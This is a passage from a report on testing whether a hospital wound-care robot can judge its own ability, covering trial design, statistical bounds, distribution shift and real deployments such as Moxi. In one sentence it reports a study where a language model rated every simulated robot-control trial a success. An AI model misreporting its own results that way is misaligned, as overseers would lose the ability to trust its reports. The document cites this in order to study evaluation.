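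*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) notes that medical researchers call a closely related problem verification bias. If doctors give the definitive test only to patients whose first test was positive, they never find the cases that the first test missed. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, the first test then appears to catch more disease than it does. In the PIOPED study of lung scans, for example, only 57 of the 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans had the definitive test.

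The wound-care team can avoid the problem by having the robot attempt the jobs it would refuse as well as those it would accept:

1. Before the first trial, the team fixes the software version, the entry threshold and the written standard for success.
2. At the door, the robot records its estimate and its entry decision. The nurse sees neither.
3. The robot attempts the delivery whatever it decided, with a nurse in the room who can stop it.
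4. Someone who doesn't know the robot's decision watches a video of the attempt and scores it against the standard.
5. The team compares the decisions with the outcomes.

The fixed rules still apply in the trial, and patients also have to agree to take part. The robot would never enter a prohibited room alone, so the team loses little by leaving those rooms out.

The nurse shouldn't see the robot's estimate because she would probably step in sooner if it predicted failure. Some deliveries that would have succeeded would then count as failures, and the self-assessment would look more accurate than it is. To keep the patient safe, she should treat every attempt as one the robot would have refused.

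In the real-robot tests in *F4R* (2026), an evaluator judged videos without knowing which method had controlled the robot, and counted unclear outcomes as failures. This is cautious for jobs the robot accepted, but for jobs it refused, every unclear outcome makes the refusal look justified. The team should score unclear outcomes once as failures and once as successes, and report both results.

The robot shouldn't score its own performance. *From Language to Action* (2026) compared language models' assessments of their own success at controlling a simulated robot with the actual state of the simulation. DeepSeek V3.1 rated every trial a success. Claude 4 Sonnet was the only model that never wrongly rated a trial a success, but it also never failed, so the test couldn't show whether it would have recognised a failure.

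### When staff step in

When a nurse stops the robot's arm, the team cannot see what the arm would have done. It might have caught an infusion line or stopped by itself.

Developers of self-driving cars have the same difficulty when a safety driver takes over. In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020) simulated what would have happened without each takeover. They ran the car's software from the car's position and speed at that moment and checked whether its path would have crossed anyone else's. If so, they also simulated how the other person would have reacted. More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no simulated contact. But 29 of the 47 contacts they counted over more than 6.1 million miles were simulated, and the other 18 actually happened.

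Counting every takeover as a failure would therefore have made the cars look far more dangerous than they were, while counting only actual contacts would have left out more than half of the total. Schwall and colleagues call such simulations "informative, but not definitive", although they had to predict only a few seconds of traffic. A drowsy patient reaching for a robot's arm is harder to predict, even for a few seconds, so the wound-care team will depend more on people reviewing the video.

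Suppose that during the 700 cleared jobs, the robot fails outright three times and the nurse steps in 12 times. The reviewers decide that she prevented a failure in two cases and that the robot would have managed without her in eight. They can't agree on the other two. Counting those two as failures gives a total of seven, or 1.0%. The figure would be 0.7% if the team left out the two disputed cases and 2.1% if it counted every intervention as a failure. All three figures belong in the trial report, since readers may reasonably disagree with the reviewers.

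Nurses will also differ in how soon they stop the robot. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) presents a warning system that learns from a person stopping runs that look unsafe, then warns when the robot gets into a similar situation. If two people provide the stops, the researchers propose building a separate system from each person's stops and checking how well it recognises the other's. A poor match suggests that the two disagree about what is unsafe. The wound-care team could make this check with recorded rehearsals before the trial begins.

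A nurse can also affect the outcome without stopping the robot. She might move a chair on her way in, or her presence might calm a patient who would otherwise have pushed the robot away. She should follow the robot in, stand in an agreed place and leave the furniture alone. The team could also have her watch from the doorway in some trials to see whether the robot does worse without her in the room.

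### Jobs too dangerous to attempt on a ward

A nurse can't react quickly enough to make every attempt safe. If an infusion line hangs across the robot's path, the arm could pull it out before she reaches the stop button. The team should test such cases away from patients:

| Situation | Where to test it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Chair or cup in the way | Patient room | Nurse present, robot moving slowly |
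| Line or tube across the path | Mock ward | Dummy line on a mannequin, with a gauge that records the pull |
| Patient leans on the robot or grabs it | Mock ward | Weighted frame first, then a trained actor in a harness |
| Resuscitation team arrives | Mock ward | Nurses rehearse with a mannequin |
| Patient falls in front of the robot | Simulation, then mock ward | Falling mannequin, with nobody nearby |
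| Brakes fail beside the bed | Simulation, then empty mock room | Engineers disable the brakes deliberately |

On the ward, the nurse should be able to veto any attempt. When she does, the team can photograph the room, rebuild it in the mock ward with the same furniture and equipment, and have the robot make the attempt there. The team can still compare the robot's original estimate with the outcome, but should report these results separately, because an actor playing the patient doesn't behave exactly like a real one.

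### The results of 1,000 requests

Suppose the robot has now attempted all 1,000 jobs, some of them in the mock ward. These are invented results:

| | Succeeded | Failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared | 693 | 7 | 700 |
| Not cleared | 210 | 90 | 300 |
| Total | 903 | 97 | 1,000 |

The seven failures in the top row are false clearances, and the 210 successes below them are unnecessary calls. The team can calculate four measures from the table:

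| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 700 / 1,000 | 70% |
| Failures among cleared jobs | 7 / 700 | 1.0% |
| Share of failures missed | 7 / 97 | 7.2% |
| Share of feasible jobs refused | 210 / 903 | 23.3% |

The robot would have failed 9.7% of the time if it had entered every room. Self-assessment lowers the failure rate to 1.0% of the rooms it enters, but leaves nurses to do nearly a quarter of the jobs the robot could have done.

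The 1.0% failure rate is an estimate from 700 jobs, and the true rate could be higher. If it were about 1.9%, there would be only a 5% chance of seeing seven or fewer failures in that many jobs. The team should therefore use 1.9%, the one-sided 95% upper bound, rather than 1.0% when it checks whether the robot meets a limit.

All four measures also depend on the mix of rooms. A team that tested mostly tidy rooms would get higher coverage and fewer failures from the same robot, so the test requests should come from the ward's ordinary work, in the order nurses make them.

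The results are still useful if a few jobs cannot be attempted even in the mock ward. Suppose 40 of the 300 jobs have no outcome and the robot failed at 78 of the other 260. The share of failures missed is then between 5.6% (if all 40 would have failed) and 8.2% (if none would). The share of feasible jobs refused is between 20.8% and 24.3%. These ranges are much narrower than they would be if the robot had attempted none of the 300 jobs.

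### Moving the threshold

Because the robot recorded an estimate for every job, the team can work out what would have happened with other thresholds without running the trial again. The right-hand column uses the earlier costs of five nurse-minutes for a call and 500 for a failure:

| Jobs cleared | Failures among them | Rate (upper bound) | Failures missed | Feasible jobs refused | Total cost (nurse-minutes) |
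|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 0.3% (1.6%) | 1.0% | 66.9% | 4,000 |
| 500 | 2 | 0.4% (1.3%) | 2.1% | 44.9% | 3,500 |
| 700 | 7 | 1.0% (1.9%) | 7.2% | 23.3% | 5,000 |
| 850 | 30 | 3.5% (4.8%) | 30.9% | 9.2% | 15,750 |

Calling a nurse for all 1,000 requests would also take 5,000 minutes, so the robot that clears 700 jobs saves no time. Raising the number of cleared jobs from 500 to 700 adds five failures, a failure rate of 2.5% for the extra 200 jobs. With these figures, entering alone is worthwhile only if the failure rate is below 1%. The overall rate is only 1.0% because it averages these 200 jobs with 500 much safer ones. The team should therefore check the failure rate of jobs just above the threshold as well as the average.

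The top row has the lowest observed failure rate, but its upper bound is higher than that of the row below because the robot clears fewer jobs, which leaves less evidence. A very strict threshold may therefore make the robot safer but make its safety harder to demonstrate.

If the team picks the best row after seeing the results, that row will probably look slightly better than it really is, because it scored highest partly by luck. The team should choose a threshold using one set of requests and report its performance on another.

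Norton, Admoni and colleagues name several of these measures in *Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-Robot Teams*. Their *accuracy versus rejection curve* plots how well a robot does on the tasks it accepts against the share it rejects. The threshold table gives four points on such a curve. Their *risk-averse reward* adds up separate values for correct decisions, incorrect decisions and declining to decide, much like the cost column. They also propose checking how closely a robot's uncertainty matches its performance, comparing its predicted completion times with the actual ones, and measuring how far ahead it predicts a failure. This last measure, *forecasting time*, matters inside the room because a warning half a second before the arm catches a line would be almost useless.

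Norton and colleagues also recommend counting interventions, and suggest that frequent takeovers by people indicate poorer performance in safety-critical work. The Waymo data are a reason for caution, since almost none of the takeovers prevented a contact. Norton and colleagues acknowledge that some of their metrics still need thorough experimental validation, and they call the set a starting point. The wound-care team should therefore publish the full table of outcomes with any summary score, so that others can recalculate the score.

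### Showing that serious harm is rare

The seven failures among the cleared jobs might all be dropped kits. It would be encouraging if nobody was harmed in the 700 entries, but the true rate of harm could still be well above zero.

Suppose the chance of harm in each entry is *p*. The chance of no harm in *n* independent entries is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this 5%:

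*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is about 3/*n*.

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact formula for the upper bound on the adverse event rate when no patient in an early clinical trial has an adverse event. For the wound-care robot, 700 harmless entries give an upper bound of about 0.43%, or one in 230. To show that the rate is below one in 1,000, the team needs about 3,000 harmless entries. The robot gets 20 requests a day and clears 70% of them, so this would take about seven months. If it harms one patient during that time, the team will need about 4,700 entries in total, with no second event.

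Only cleared jobs count towards the 3,000, because those are the ones where the robot will enter the room alone. If the nurse had to grab the robot's arm to prevent an injury, the team has to count that entry as harmful, or it will be measuring how well the nurse protects patients.

Most published robot tests are much too small to show whether a robot's self-assessment can be trusted. *Physical AI* (2026) calculates that a robot with no failures in 20 trials could still have a failure rate of up to 13.9%, and one with no failures in 50 trials could have a rate of up to 5.8%. *RoboLab* (2026) reports that with ten trials per task, the margin of error is about 19 percentage points for a robot that succeeds around 90% of the time. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) cites a warning from the Toyota Research Institute's robot-learning team that many papers may be "measuring statistical noise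 due to insufficient statistical power".

Teams can run fewer trials when comparing two versions of a robot. *Physical AI* describes a sequential test that lets researchers stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough, which can cut trials by up to 32%. Continuous scores can help even more. In an example from *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, a difference that took 80 pass-or-fail trials to establish took only 18 with a continuous score. The wound-care team could record how close the arm came to the nearest tube on each delivery to compare two software versions. But a large average distance doesn't rule out a rare contact, so the team still needs the 3,000 entries.

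### Repeated trials in the same rooms

The formula assumes the entries are independent. Entries into the same room usually aren't, because they share a doorway, a layout and often a patient. If the robot gets past the bed in one room on Monday, it will probably do so again on Tuesday, so the second success adds less information than a success in a new room.

Statisticians measure this similarity with a correlation, ρ. It is 0 if trials in the same room are no more alike than trials in different rooms, and 1 if every trial in a room ends the same way. With *m* trials in each room, the number of independent trials that would provide the same information is:

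effective number = total number / (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

If trials in the same room have a correlation of 0.05, 50 trials in each of 20 rooms are equivalent to 1,000 / (1 + 49 × 0.05), or about 290, independent trials. If none of the 1,000 trials caused harm, the upper bound on the rate of harm is therefore about 1%, rather than the 0.3% that 1,000 independent trials would give. At this correlation, any number of trials in the same 20 rooms would be equivalent to at most 400 independent trials. Running 1,000 trials in 200 rooms, with five in each, would be equivalent to about 830.

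The same correction applies to the false clearances. If the 700 cleared jobs came from 20 rooms, 35 in each, they would provide only as much information as about 260 independent jobs. The upper bound on the failure rate would rise from 1.9% to about 2.7%.

The result depends heavily on the correlation, which the team has to estimate from its own data. If it were 0.10 instead of 0.05, the 1,000 trials in 20 rooms would be worth only about 170 independent trials. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), which describes a benchmark for industrial robots, warns that methods for handling such dependence can be unreliable when there are few groups. It also discusses a different kind of dependence, in which one job changes the conditions for the next. On a ward, for example, a robot that nudges a chair in the morning could make its own afternoon delivery harder.

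What counts as a new room depends on what the team wants to claim. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* argues that to claim a robot can handle unfamiliar objects, researchers need many objects rather than many attempts with a few. Similarly, to make a claim about rooms the robot has never visited, the team needs many rooms. The same physical room with a new patient and different equipment may count as partly new.

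Repeating a test is still useful for diagnosis. In *RoboVAST*, Pasch, Wiest and colleagues (2026) ran simulated robots 20 times in each set-up to distinguish systematic failures from chance ones. If the robot fails every time in a particular room, something about that room is causing the failure, and the hospital can rearrange the room or leave it off the approved list.

### Results by room and patient group

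An overall failure rate of 1.0% could combine one failure in 560 deliveries to single rooms (0.2%) with six in 140 deliveries to shared rooms (4.3%). The hospital could approve the robot for single rooms and keep it out of shared ones, but only if someone had separated the results by room type.

The team should do the same for the other attributes in the operating conditions, and for groups of patients, such as those with poor hearing or sight, whom the iodine trial left out. It should also compare how often the robot refuses feasible jobs in each group. If it refuses most rooms with a drip stand, the sickest patients will benefit little. Calibration can also be good overall but poor for a particular group.

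Small groups provide little evidence. The 3/*n* rule applies to each group separately, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains for drug trials. If only 30 of the cleared deliveries went to patients with poor hearing and all succeeded, the failure rate for this group could still be nearly 10%. The team should also choose the groups in advance. If it searches 40 groups afterwards, a few will probably look unusually bad or good by chance.

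Results can also differ between buildings. *On realizing autonomous transport services in multi story buildings* tested a delivery robot that opens doors and rides lifts. It completed 88.6% of 79 tasks in a care home for the elderly and 80.0% of 40 tasks in the researchers' own office building. With so few tasks, the difference could easily be chance, but the results do show that a team can't assume a robot will do best in the building where its developers work.

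### What simulation can add

Pasch and colleagues show how much testing is possible in simulation. They ran more than 100,000 navigation trials in 5,480 set-ups on five indoor maps, varying the routes, obstacles, sensor noise and software settings. The robots drove 1,873 km in more than 1,800 hours of simulated time. At 20 deliveries a day, a wound-care robot would take over 13 years to make 100,000 deliveries.

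Running a large number of simulated trials can create false confidence, because every trial repeats any mistake in the simulator, such as making infusion lines too easy to see. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) treats real trials as the gold standard but notes that running many of them is expensive.

One compromise is to repeat some of the simulated jobs in real rooms. Suppose the robot succeeds in 97% of 2,000 simulated deliveries. The team recreates 100 of them in real rooms, where the robot succeeds 91 times, compared with 96 in simulation. The simulation overestimated the success rate by about five percentage points, so a better estimate for the 2,000 deliveries is 92%. This estimate is still uncertain by several points, mostly because it depends on only 100 real deliveries.

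A simulator used to test self-assessment has to reproduce the robot's estimates as well as its successes. Simulated images are often cleaner than real ones, so the robot might spot every cluttered table in simulation but miss some on the ward. The share of failures it misses would then look too low, even if the simulator predicted the arm's movements perfectly. The team should also check the estimates in the 100 paired deliveries.

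### Ward-navigation tests at Asan Medical Center

Published tests in hospitals are rare and much simpler than the trial described above. Kim, Hyun and colleagues (2026), in *Development of smart patient care robot with enhanced autonomous navigation*, tested a robot that their laboratory at Asan Medical Center in Seoul is developing to watch for falls and fevers, especially at night. The robot is 760 mm wide and the hospital's standard doors are about 900 mm, which leaves about 70 mm on each side. It navigated with a single 2D laser scanner and a map.

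The researchers divided a hospital hallway into three sections, two of which included a doorway. The robot first drove each section ten times and succeeded in 60%, 40% and 60% of the runs. Hitting a wall counted as a failure. The researchers then marked unneeded spaces on the map as obstacles, so that the robot would take simpler routes with fewer sharp turns and go through the middle of each doorway.

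The reported improvements after a validation of 60 trials were 31.67, 36.67 and 30 percentage points, which brings the success rates in the three sections to 91.7%, 76.7% and 90%. These rates match 55, 46 and 54 successes if the robot made 60 trials in each section. The improvement is too large to be plausibly due to chance, but the ten earlier runs per section are too few to measure its size precisely. A robot that had to complete all three sections in a row would succeed only about 63% of the time if failures in each section were independent.

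These tests are useful evidence about one part of the wound-care robot's job. They show that an ordinary hospital door can be a serious obstacle, and that a better map can help considerably without new sensors. But 180 trials on three fixed routes provide little evidence about other routes. With the correlation of 0.05 used above, they would provide about as much information as 46 independent trials.

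Kim and colleagues tested their robot with no patients or staff moving nearby. They argue that it will work mainly when few people are about, and that it can treat someone moving slowly as a stationary obstacle. This may be reasonable for much of the night, but not when a nurse is hurrying to an emergency. They left fall detection and heart-rate measurement to later work. The robot had no bedside task and made no prediction before each run, so the study contains no evidence about self-assessment. Such evidence would be fairly easy to add. The robot could record its estimated chance of getting through each door before it tried, and the researchers could compare those estimates with the collisions.

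### When the ward changes

The results of a trial apply to the situations in the trial. *Distribution shift* is a difference between those situations and the ones the robot now meets. It can happen when a hospital buys new beds, moves the robot to another ward or admits different patients.

*An in-situ participatory approach for assistive robots* describes how this can happen within weeks. A robot patrolled an intermediate-care centre for two months and made 7,656 room inspections in 641 rounds. Between the third and fourth weeks, palliative patients and unfamiliar staff arrived, and use of the robot dropped noticeably. The figures measure how much staff used the robot, not how well it worked, but a trial that ended in the third week would have included none of the new patients.

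Distribution shift also weakens the guarantee given by conformal prediction. Feldman and colleagues' warning system uses conformal prediction to catch a chosen share of failures, such as 95%. They measure a shift by its *total variation distance*, *d*, the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new conditions give to any event. It is 0 if nothing has changed and 1 if the old and new failures have nothing in common. With *N* recorded failures, the guarantee can fall by as much as:

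*N*/(*N* + 1) × (2*d* − *d*²)

The inequality sign in the printed theorem is reversed, but the researchers use the result as a lower limit on the remaining guarantee. For the wound-care robot, *N* could be the 97 failures in the trial. If *d* is 0.1, the loss is up to 0.99 × 0.19, or about 19 percentage points, so a 95% guarantee could fall to 76%. Even if *d* is only 0.02, the guarantee could fall to 91%.

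This is the worst case, and it depends on how much the robot's failures change rather than how much the ward does. Repainting the walls would not weaken the guarantee if the failures stayed the same. If only the mix of known failures changes, *d* is at most half the sum of the absolute changes in their shares. For example, suppose 70% of failures in the trial involved clutter and 30% involved tubes, and the new ward has an equal number of each. Each share has changed by 0.2, so *d* is at most 0.2, and the guarantee could fall from 95% to about 59%.

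In practice the loss may be much smaller. Feldman and colleagues simulated a small drone that could crash into pillars in two parts of a room. When the recorded failures included crashes in both parts, the warning system missed about 5% of later failures, as intended, even when the mix changed considerably. With records from only one part, it missed many more as crashes in the other part became common, and the loss was close to the theoretical limit. This is another reason to stage dangerous failures in the mock ward, since a warning system built from records with no caught infusion lines may not recognise one.

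*When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to preserve the guarantee by adjusting to the change. The robot must be able to measure something that indicates how conditions have changed, such as traffic density. A generative model learns from past data how prediction errors vary with this quantity. During operation, the robot measures the quantity, generates artificial errors to match and uses them to decide how much space to leave around people or vehicles. It then adds a margin in case the artificial errors differ from the real ones.

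The researchers tested this in a simulated corridor where a vehicle had to avoid two moving obstacles. They created ten sets of shifted conditions and trained the model on five. With the extra margin, the method met its 90% target in all ten. A version that used the artificial data without the margin collided often when it planned the whole route at the start, as did a version that relied on data from the original conditions. Replanning along the way prevented many of these collisions. The full method took less than half a second per planning step, which is probably fast enough for a slow robot.

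For the wound-care robot, the measured quantity might be the number of people in the room or how quickly they are moving. The method would be less suited to a new type of bed, because that change isn't an increase or decrease in something the robot already measures. The method also needs an estimate of how large the shift is, which Rahaman and colleagues obtain from a small amount of data from the new conditions or from similar ones they have already seen. A hospital opening a new kind of ward may have neither, in which case it would need to run new trials with nurses present.

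Changes to the robot matter as much as changes to the ward. *Physical AI* points out that altering how often a robot updates its movements, or how many past observations it uses, changes the system under test. Schwall and colleagues likewise simulated each takeover with the software the car was running at the time, because later versions had already learned from those events. If the wound-care robot's maker sends an update halfway through the 3,000 entries, the team can't simply combine the entries from before and after it. The team could first rerun the stored sensor recordings through the new software. If the entry decisions change, the old table of 1,000 requests no longer describes the robot. If they don't, the team still has to test whether the arm moves as it did before.

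## What happens when a robot overstates or understates its ability

During a trial, a nurse stands by to catch the robot's mistakes. When the robot works alone, it can injure a patient if it overstates its ability and enters a room it should not. If it understates its ability, it can take a nurse away from a patient unnecessarily. Hospitals' accounts of their robots describe many failures and calls for help, and what happened on the ward afterward. They don't include the robots' estimates of their own ability, so readers can't tell from them how often a robot misjudged itself.

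### From a false clearance to harm

A false clearance leads to harm in stages. The robot enters because its estimate is high, the room turns out to differ from what the estimate assumed, and the robot carries on until it or a person notices. Some of these failures can go unnoticed for a long time:

| Outcome | What the robot wrongly assumed | How staff would probably find out |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | The visitor would stay seated | At once, if the visitor can call out |
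| Pulled line | Nothing hung between it and the table | From a pump alarm or bleeding, perhaps minutes later |
| Wrong patient | The person in the bed was the one on the order | When a nurse looks for the kit |
| Missed delivery | The kit had reached the right table | When a nurse comes to change the dressing |
| Blocked access | Nobody would need the doorway | When somebody does |
| Frightened patient | The patient was awake and expecting it | Only if the patient tells them |

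A robot may record a delivery as a success even when the item goes missing or reaches the wrong patient, so these failures are easy to underrate. *Charting Nurse-led Innovation*, a report by the Delaware hospital group ChristianaCare on its three delivery robots, describes how items go astray. The menu of destinations had more than 80 entries, and some didn't match the names nurses used for their wards, so the robots took some items to the wrong place. Nurses didn't always hear the delivery chime, and items sometimes sat unclaimed. The robots left insulin at a central drop-off point, where nurses had to search for it or phone the pharmacy. Such a delay can matter a lot for insulin, though it hardly matters for a patient's belongings.

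Proof News reports that a Moxi robot at Tacoma General Hospital in Washington State followed a nurse into a lift and wedged her into a corner. She had to ride to the robot's floor, wait for it to leave and go back down. A colleague told the story anonymously and didn't mention an injury. The delay would have been much more serious if the nurse had been on her way to an emergency.

Neither source describes a robot pulling out a patient's line, but the robots in both worked mainly in corridors and at nurses' stations, so the lack of such reports is weak evidence about the wound-care robot.

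### What injury records can and cannot show

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 813* describes an injury outside hospitals. In September 2023, a delivery robot made by Starship Technologies reportedly reversed into an employee on Arizona State University's campus, knocked her down, and then moved towards her again while she was on the ground. The entry doesn't establish why the robot reversed, so we can't tell whether it had overestimated its ability. The second movement is still a warning for hospitals, where a robot that has just hit someone should stay still until a person has checked that it can move safely.

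The entry rests on two news articles, which appeared a year after the accident, when journalists obtained the police report. A similar accident in a hospital might never reach the police or the press. Each of the other places to look has gaps too:

- Regulators' databases of medical-device problems may leave out a robot whose maker sells it as a delivery cart.
- Workplace-injury records cover staff, but not patients or visitors.
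- Hospitals usually keep their own incident reports confidential.

A search that found no injuries would not show that hospital robots have injured nobody. A list of injuries would not give an injury rate without the number of rooms the robots had entered. To identify false clearances, investigators would need the robot's estimate from just before each accident.

Even a large number of deliveries may provide little evidence of safety. ChristianaCare counted more than 48,600 between April 2022 and August 2025, and its report mentions no injuries but doesn't state that there were none. If there were none, the 3/*n* rule would put the injury rate below about one in 16,000 deliveries. However, attendants helped the robots for much of that time, and the result would apply mainly to deliveries to nurses' stations, not to a robot reaching across a patient's bed.

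### A robot that checked for fallen patients

*An in-situ participatory approach for assistive robots* provides more direct evidence, from a fall-checking robot that entered occupied rooms by itself at an intermediate-care centre in Badalona, Spain. Most patients there were elderly and recovering from bone or joint problems. The robot drove into each room on its round, stopped at set points and turned its head to look for anyone on the floor. It could also warn staff when a high-risk patient was out of bed or behind a closed door. Staff had asked for it to report every possible fall, as long as they could easily dismiss false alarms.

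| Alarm | Total | Correct | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient on the floor | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| High-risk patient out of bed | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Door closed | 68 | 28 | 40 |
| Robot stuck | 225 | Not classified | Not classified |

The figures for closed doors are unreliable because staff on some shifts recorded correct alarms as false and false alarms as correct. It is clear enough, though, that the robot missed all three patients who fell during the deployment, because it was idle or in other rooms.

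The robot raised a false fall alarm in about one of every 550 room inspections, but real falls were even rarer. Even if the robot had been in the right room each time and had recognised all three falls, only three of its 17 fall alarms would have been correct. A hospital that knows only the false alarm rate could therefore badly overestimate how useful the alarms will be.

Staff and patients nevertheless found the robot reassuring. One nurse said it gave "peace of mind", and others reported that patients felt watched over. The researchers call this a possible placebo effect. The effect could be dangerous if it led nurses to check on patients less often, although the study doesn't report whether they did. The robot patrolled for an average of only 6.7 hours a day and could see into only one room at a time.

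Familiarity with the robot didn't correct the misunderstanding. Before the staff's first training session, their ratings of their own understanding did not differ significantly from their scores on a short test. By week ten, they rated their understanding significantly higher than their scores justified. One sceptical staff member lay on the floor to see whether the robot would detect them. It didn't, and the staff member reported that "we no longer have confidence in it". This conclusion was sensible, and more hospitals should test robots this way before relying on them.

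The robot also got stuck about once every 90 minutes of patrolling, and staff had to move the obstacle or take the robot back to its charger. They pressed the emergency button 45 times and restarted the whole system 36 times. The researchers think staff kept using the robot partly because they knew it was a prototype, and partly because any one person could deal with a problem quickly while the others carried on working. Hospital managers also supported the project, so some staff may have felt they had to use the robot. PAL Robotics, which makes the robot, took part in the research.

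A nurse said that only one patient didn't want the robot in the room. Staff suggested that it greet people before entering and complained that its screen was too bright at night. The researchers added a sound at the door and dimmed the screen. Both changes would suit the wound-care robot, since a patient who wakes to a bright screen beside the bed could easily be frightened.

### Nurses who had to look after their robots

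A robot that understates its ability stays outside the room and calls a nurse unnecessarily. The patient still gets the kit, but the nurse has to take over. In hospitals near Seattle, the work of helping the Moxi robot eventually outweighed its benefits for many nurses.

MultiCare, which runs 13 hospitals in Washington State, introduced the Moxi robot to carry blood samples, supplies and medicines, and had 14 of them at the pilot's peak. Atalia Lapkin, an intensive-care nurse at Good Samaritan Hospital, told Proof News that the robot often got lost, called for help at lift buttons and moved back and forth because it couldn't tell which lift to take. If something blocked its charging spot, it spun in circles. Eventually it needed a handler to walk with it.

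The nurses responded by giving Moxi less important work. Lapkin and her colleagues didn't trust it with blood samples, because a sample that reached the lab too late would have to be replaced, delaying a critically ill patient's care. Another nurse said their most common use of the robot was sending sweets to other floors. Good Samaritan stopped using Moxi in July 2024 and Tacoma General stopped in August 2025, when managers told staff that the robots had not been used extensively.

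Andrea Thomaz, Diligent's chief executive, replied that MultiCare had been an important early partner and helped the company improve how the robot works with lifts. Diligent had kept engineers at the hospitals for an extended period. MultiCare's spokesperson, Scott Thompson, described the pilot as a way to explore new technology and learn what worked and what needed adjustment. According to *14 Robots Were Supposed to Help Nurses. The Experiment Failed*, Moxi's creators don't regard the end of the programme as a failure.

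The nurses had other reasons to resent the robot. It arrived during contract negotiations, when they were asking for more staff so they could take breaks. Their hospitals also had pneumatic tubes to send small items between floors, although Thomaz points out that Moxi can carry bulkier loads and make several stops. Proof News quotes only a few nurses, and people with complaints may be more willing to talk. But their account is credible because a hospital much more enthusiastic about its robots had similar problems.

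### The pilots backed by the nurses' association

That hospital, ChristianaCare's campus in Newark, Delaware, ran its pilot with $1.5 million from the American Nurses Foundation. The pilot began with two robots and two full-time attendants, who used remote controls to get the robots through lifts, manual doors and crowded corridors. By 2024 one attendant looked after three robots from 9 a.m. to 4 p.m. ChristianaCare found that deliveries took about five minutes less when an attendant helped, and that attendants prevented the longest delays.

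An early account, the American Nurses Association's *Nurse Innovator Spotlight Kat Collard*, reported that nearly 10,000 robot deliveries between April and November 2022 had saved staff nearly 5,000 hours, or about half an hour per delivery. ChristianaCare later acknowledged that it had not initially measured how long such tasks took without a robot, so the saving is hard to verify. Two full-time attendants would also have worked roughly 2,500 hours together over the same months, which would cancel about half of the reported saving.

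The robots took about 38 minutes on average for a pickup and drop-off, which limited what nurses would use them for. In one test, the hospital's record system automatically sent a robot with equipment such as pain-relief pumps as soon as a doctor ordered it. This worked, but nurses thought the wait was risky and preferred to fetch urgent equipment themselves. On 12 beds, they could press a button to summon a robot loaded with supplies, but they rarely did. The hospital has kept two robots, mostly for discharge medicines and equipment, and nurses are no longer the main intended users.

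*Robotics and the Impact on Nursing Practice* (Tietze and McBride, 2020), a report that the American Nurses Association produced with Diligent, describes earlier trials of Moxi at three Texas hospitals. The robot took admission kits to newly cleaned rooms, left linen outside patients' doors and carried samples to the lab. These tasks suit a robot with limited abilities because it can do them without approaching a patient. At the Dallas hospital, though, charge nurses filled in forms each shift so that Diligent's engineers could program the robot's work, and a count of completed deliveries would not include this planning time.

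Tietze and McBride collected 119 staff comments and grouped them into 33 themes. The largest group of themes, at 21.2%, concerned the robot's positive impact or performance. Complaints included having to avoid bumping into it. The percentages match counts out of the 33 themes, not the 119 comments, so they don't show what share of the comments was favourable.

In most of these cases, the robot probably did need the help. A Moxi that calls for help because it can't choose a lift is judging its ability correctly. These accounts don't give the number of unnecessary calls, but they help in estimating how much one would disrupt a nurse's work, since she has to stop what she is doing to find out whether the robot needs her.

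### How unnecessary calls add up

In the invented trial of 1,000 requests, the robot called staff 300 times, and 210 of those calls were unnecessary. At 20 requests a day, the ward would get about four unnecessary calls a day. If each takes five minutes, the ward loses about 20 minutes a day, which may be tolerable. But some calls take longer. ChristianaCare describes a nurse borrowing supplies from a neighbouring ward, which might take three minutes on foot but 15 by robot, because a second nurse has to stop work, summon the robot, wait and load it. At 15 minutes each, the four calls would take about an hour.

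The patient also waits longer when the robot asks for help late. If the wound-care robot spends ten minutes collecting the kit and driving to the room before deciding that it needs help, the nurse could have delivered the kit by then. The robot should therefore check whatever it can before it leaves the store room. For example, if the patient's record shows new isolation precautions, the robot can refuse immediately.

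Nurses may also learn that most calls can wait. Making the robot more cautious strengthens this lesson, as the four thresholds from the invented trial show:

| Jobs cleared | Calls to staff | Unnecessary calls | Share of calls that are unnecessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 850 | 150 | 83 | 55% |
| 700 | 300 | 210 | 70% |
| 500 | 500 | 405 | 81% |
| 300 | 700 | 604 | 86% |

With the strictest threshold, six out of seven of the robot's calls are unnecessary. A nurse who therefore assumes that the robot doesn't need her may respond late when it does. There is little evidence that hospital robots have this effect. The Spanish staff kept using their robot despite its false alarms, and the study doesn't report whether they became slower to respond. The risk is still plausible, especially on a ward where nurses already hear alarms from many other machines.

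### How well people step in

A robot's call for help is only useful if the person who answers can help. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) asked 27 people to supervise a simulated robot exploring tunnels. Eleven were novices, 11 had moderate experience and five were experienced. Each person watched the same four recorded runs and could intervene once per run by marking a point for the robot to drive to. The researchers then simulated what the robot would have done next.

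Novices stepped in significantly earlier than the others, often as soon as the robot stopped or came close to a wall. More experienced people gave it time to recover. The robot explored significantly more after help from the intermediate and experienced groups than it did alone, but help from novices made no significant difference. In one of the four runs, it did better without help. Novices were nevertheless about as confident as the experienced group, with average ratings of 7.0 and 6.8 out of 10, compared with 4.2 for the intermediate group.

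Most ward nurses will be novices at steering a robot. Stepping in early may help when the robot is close to a patient's tube, but the study suggests that nurses may then send it the wrong way. A large stop button and a release handle are safer for them than a screen for plotting a new route. These results are tentative because only 19 people gave confidence ratings, the statistical tests appear to treat each person's four attempts as independent, and the participants had no patients to look after.

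Most participants preferred the robot to ask for help rather than leave them to notice that it was in trouble, and this preference was strongest among novices. So people don't necessarily object to a robot calling for help. If a robot never called, nurses would have to keep watching it, which would take more of their time than answering calls.

### How people react when a robot gets it wrong

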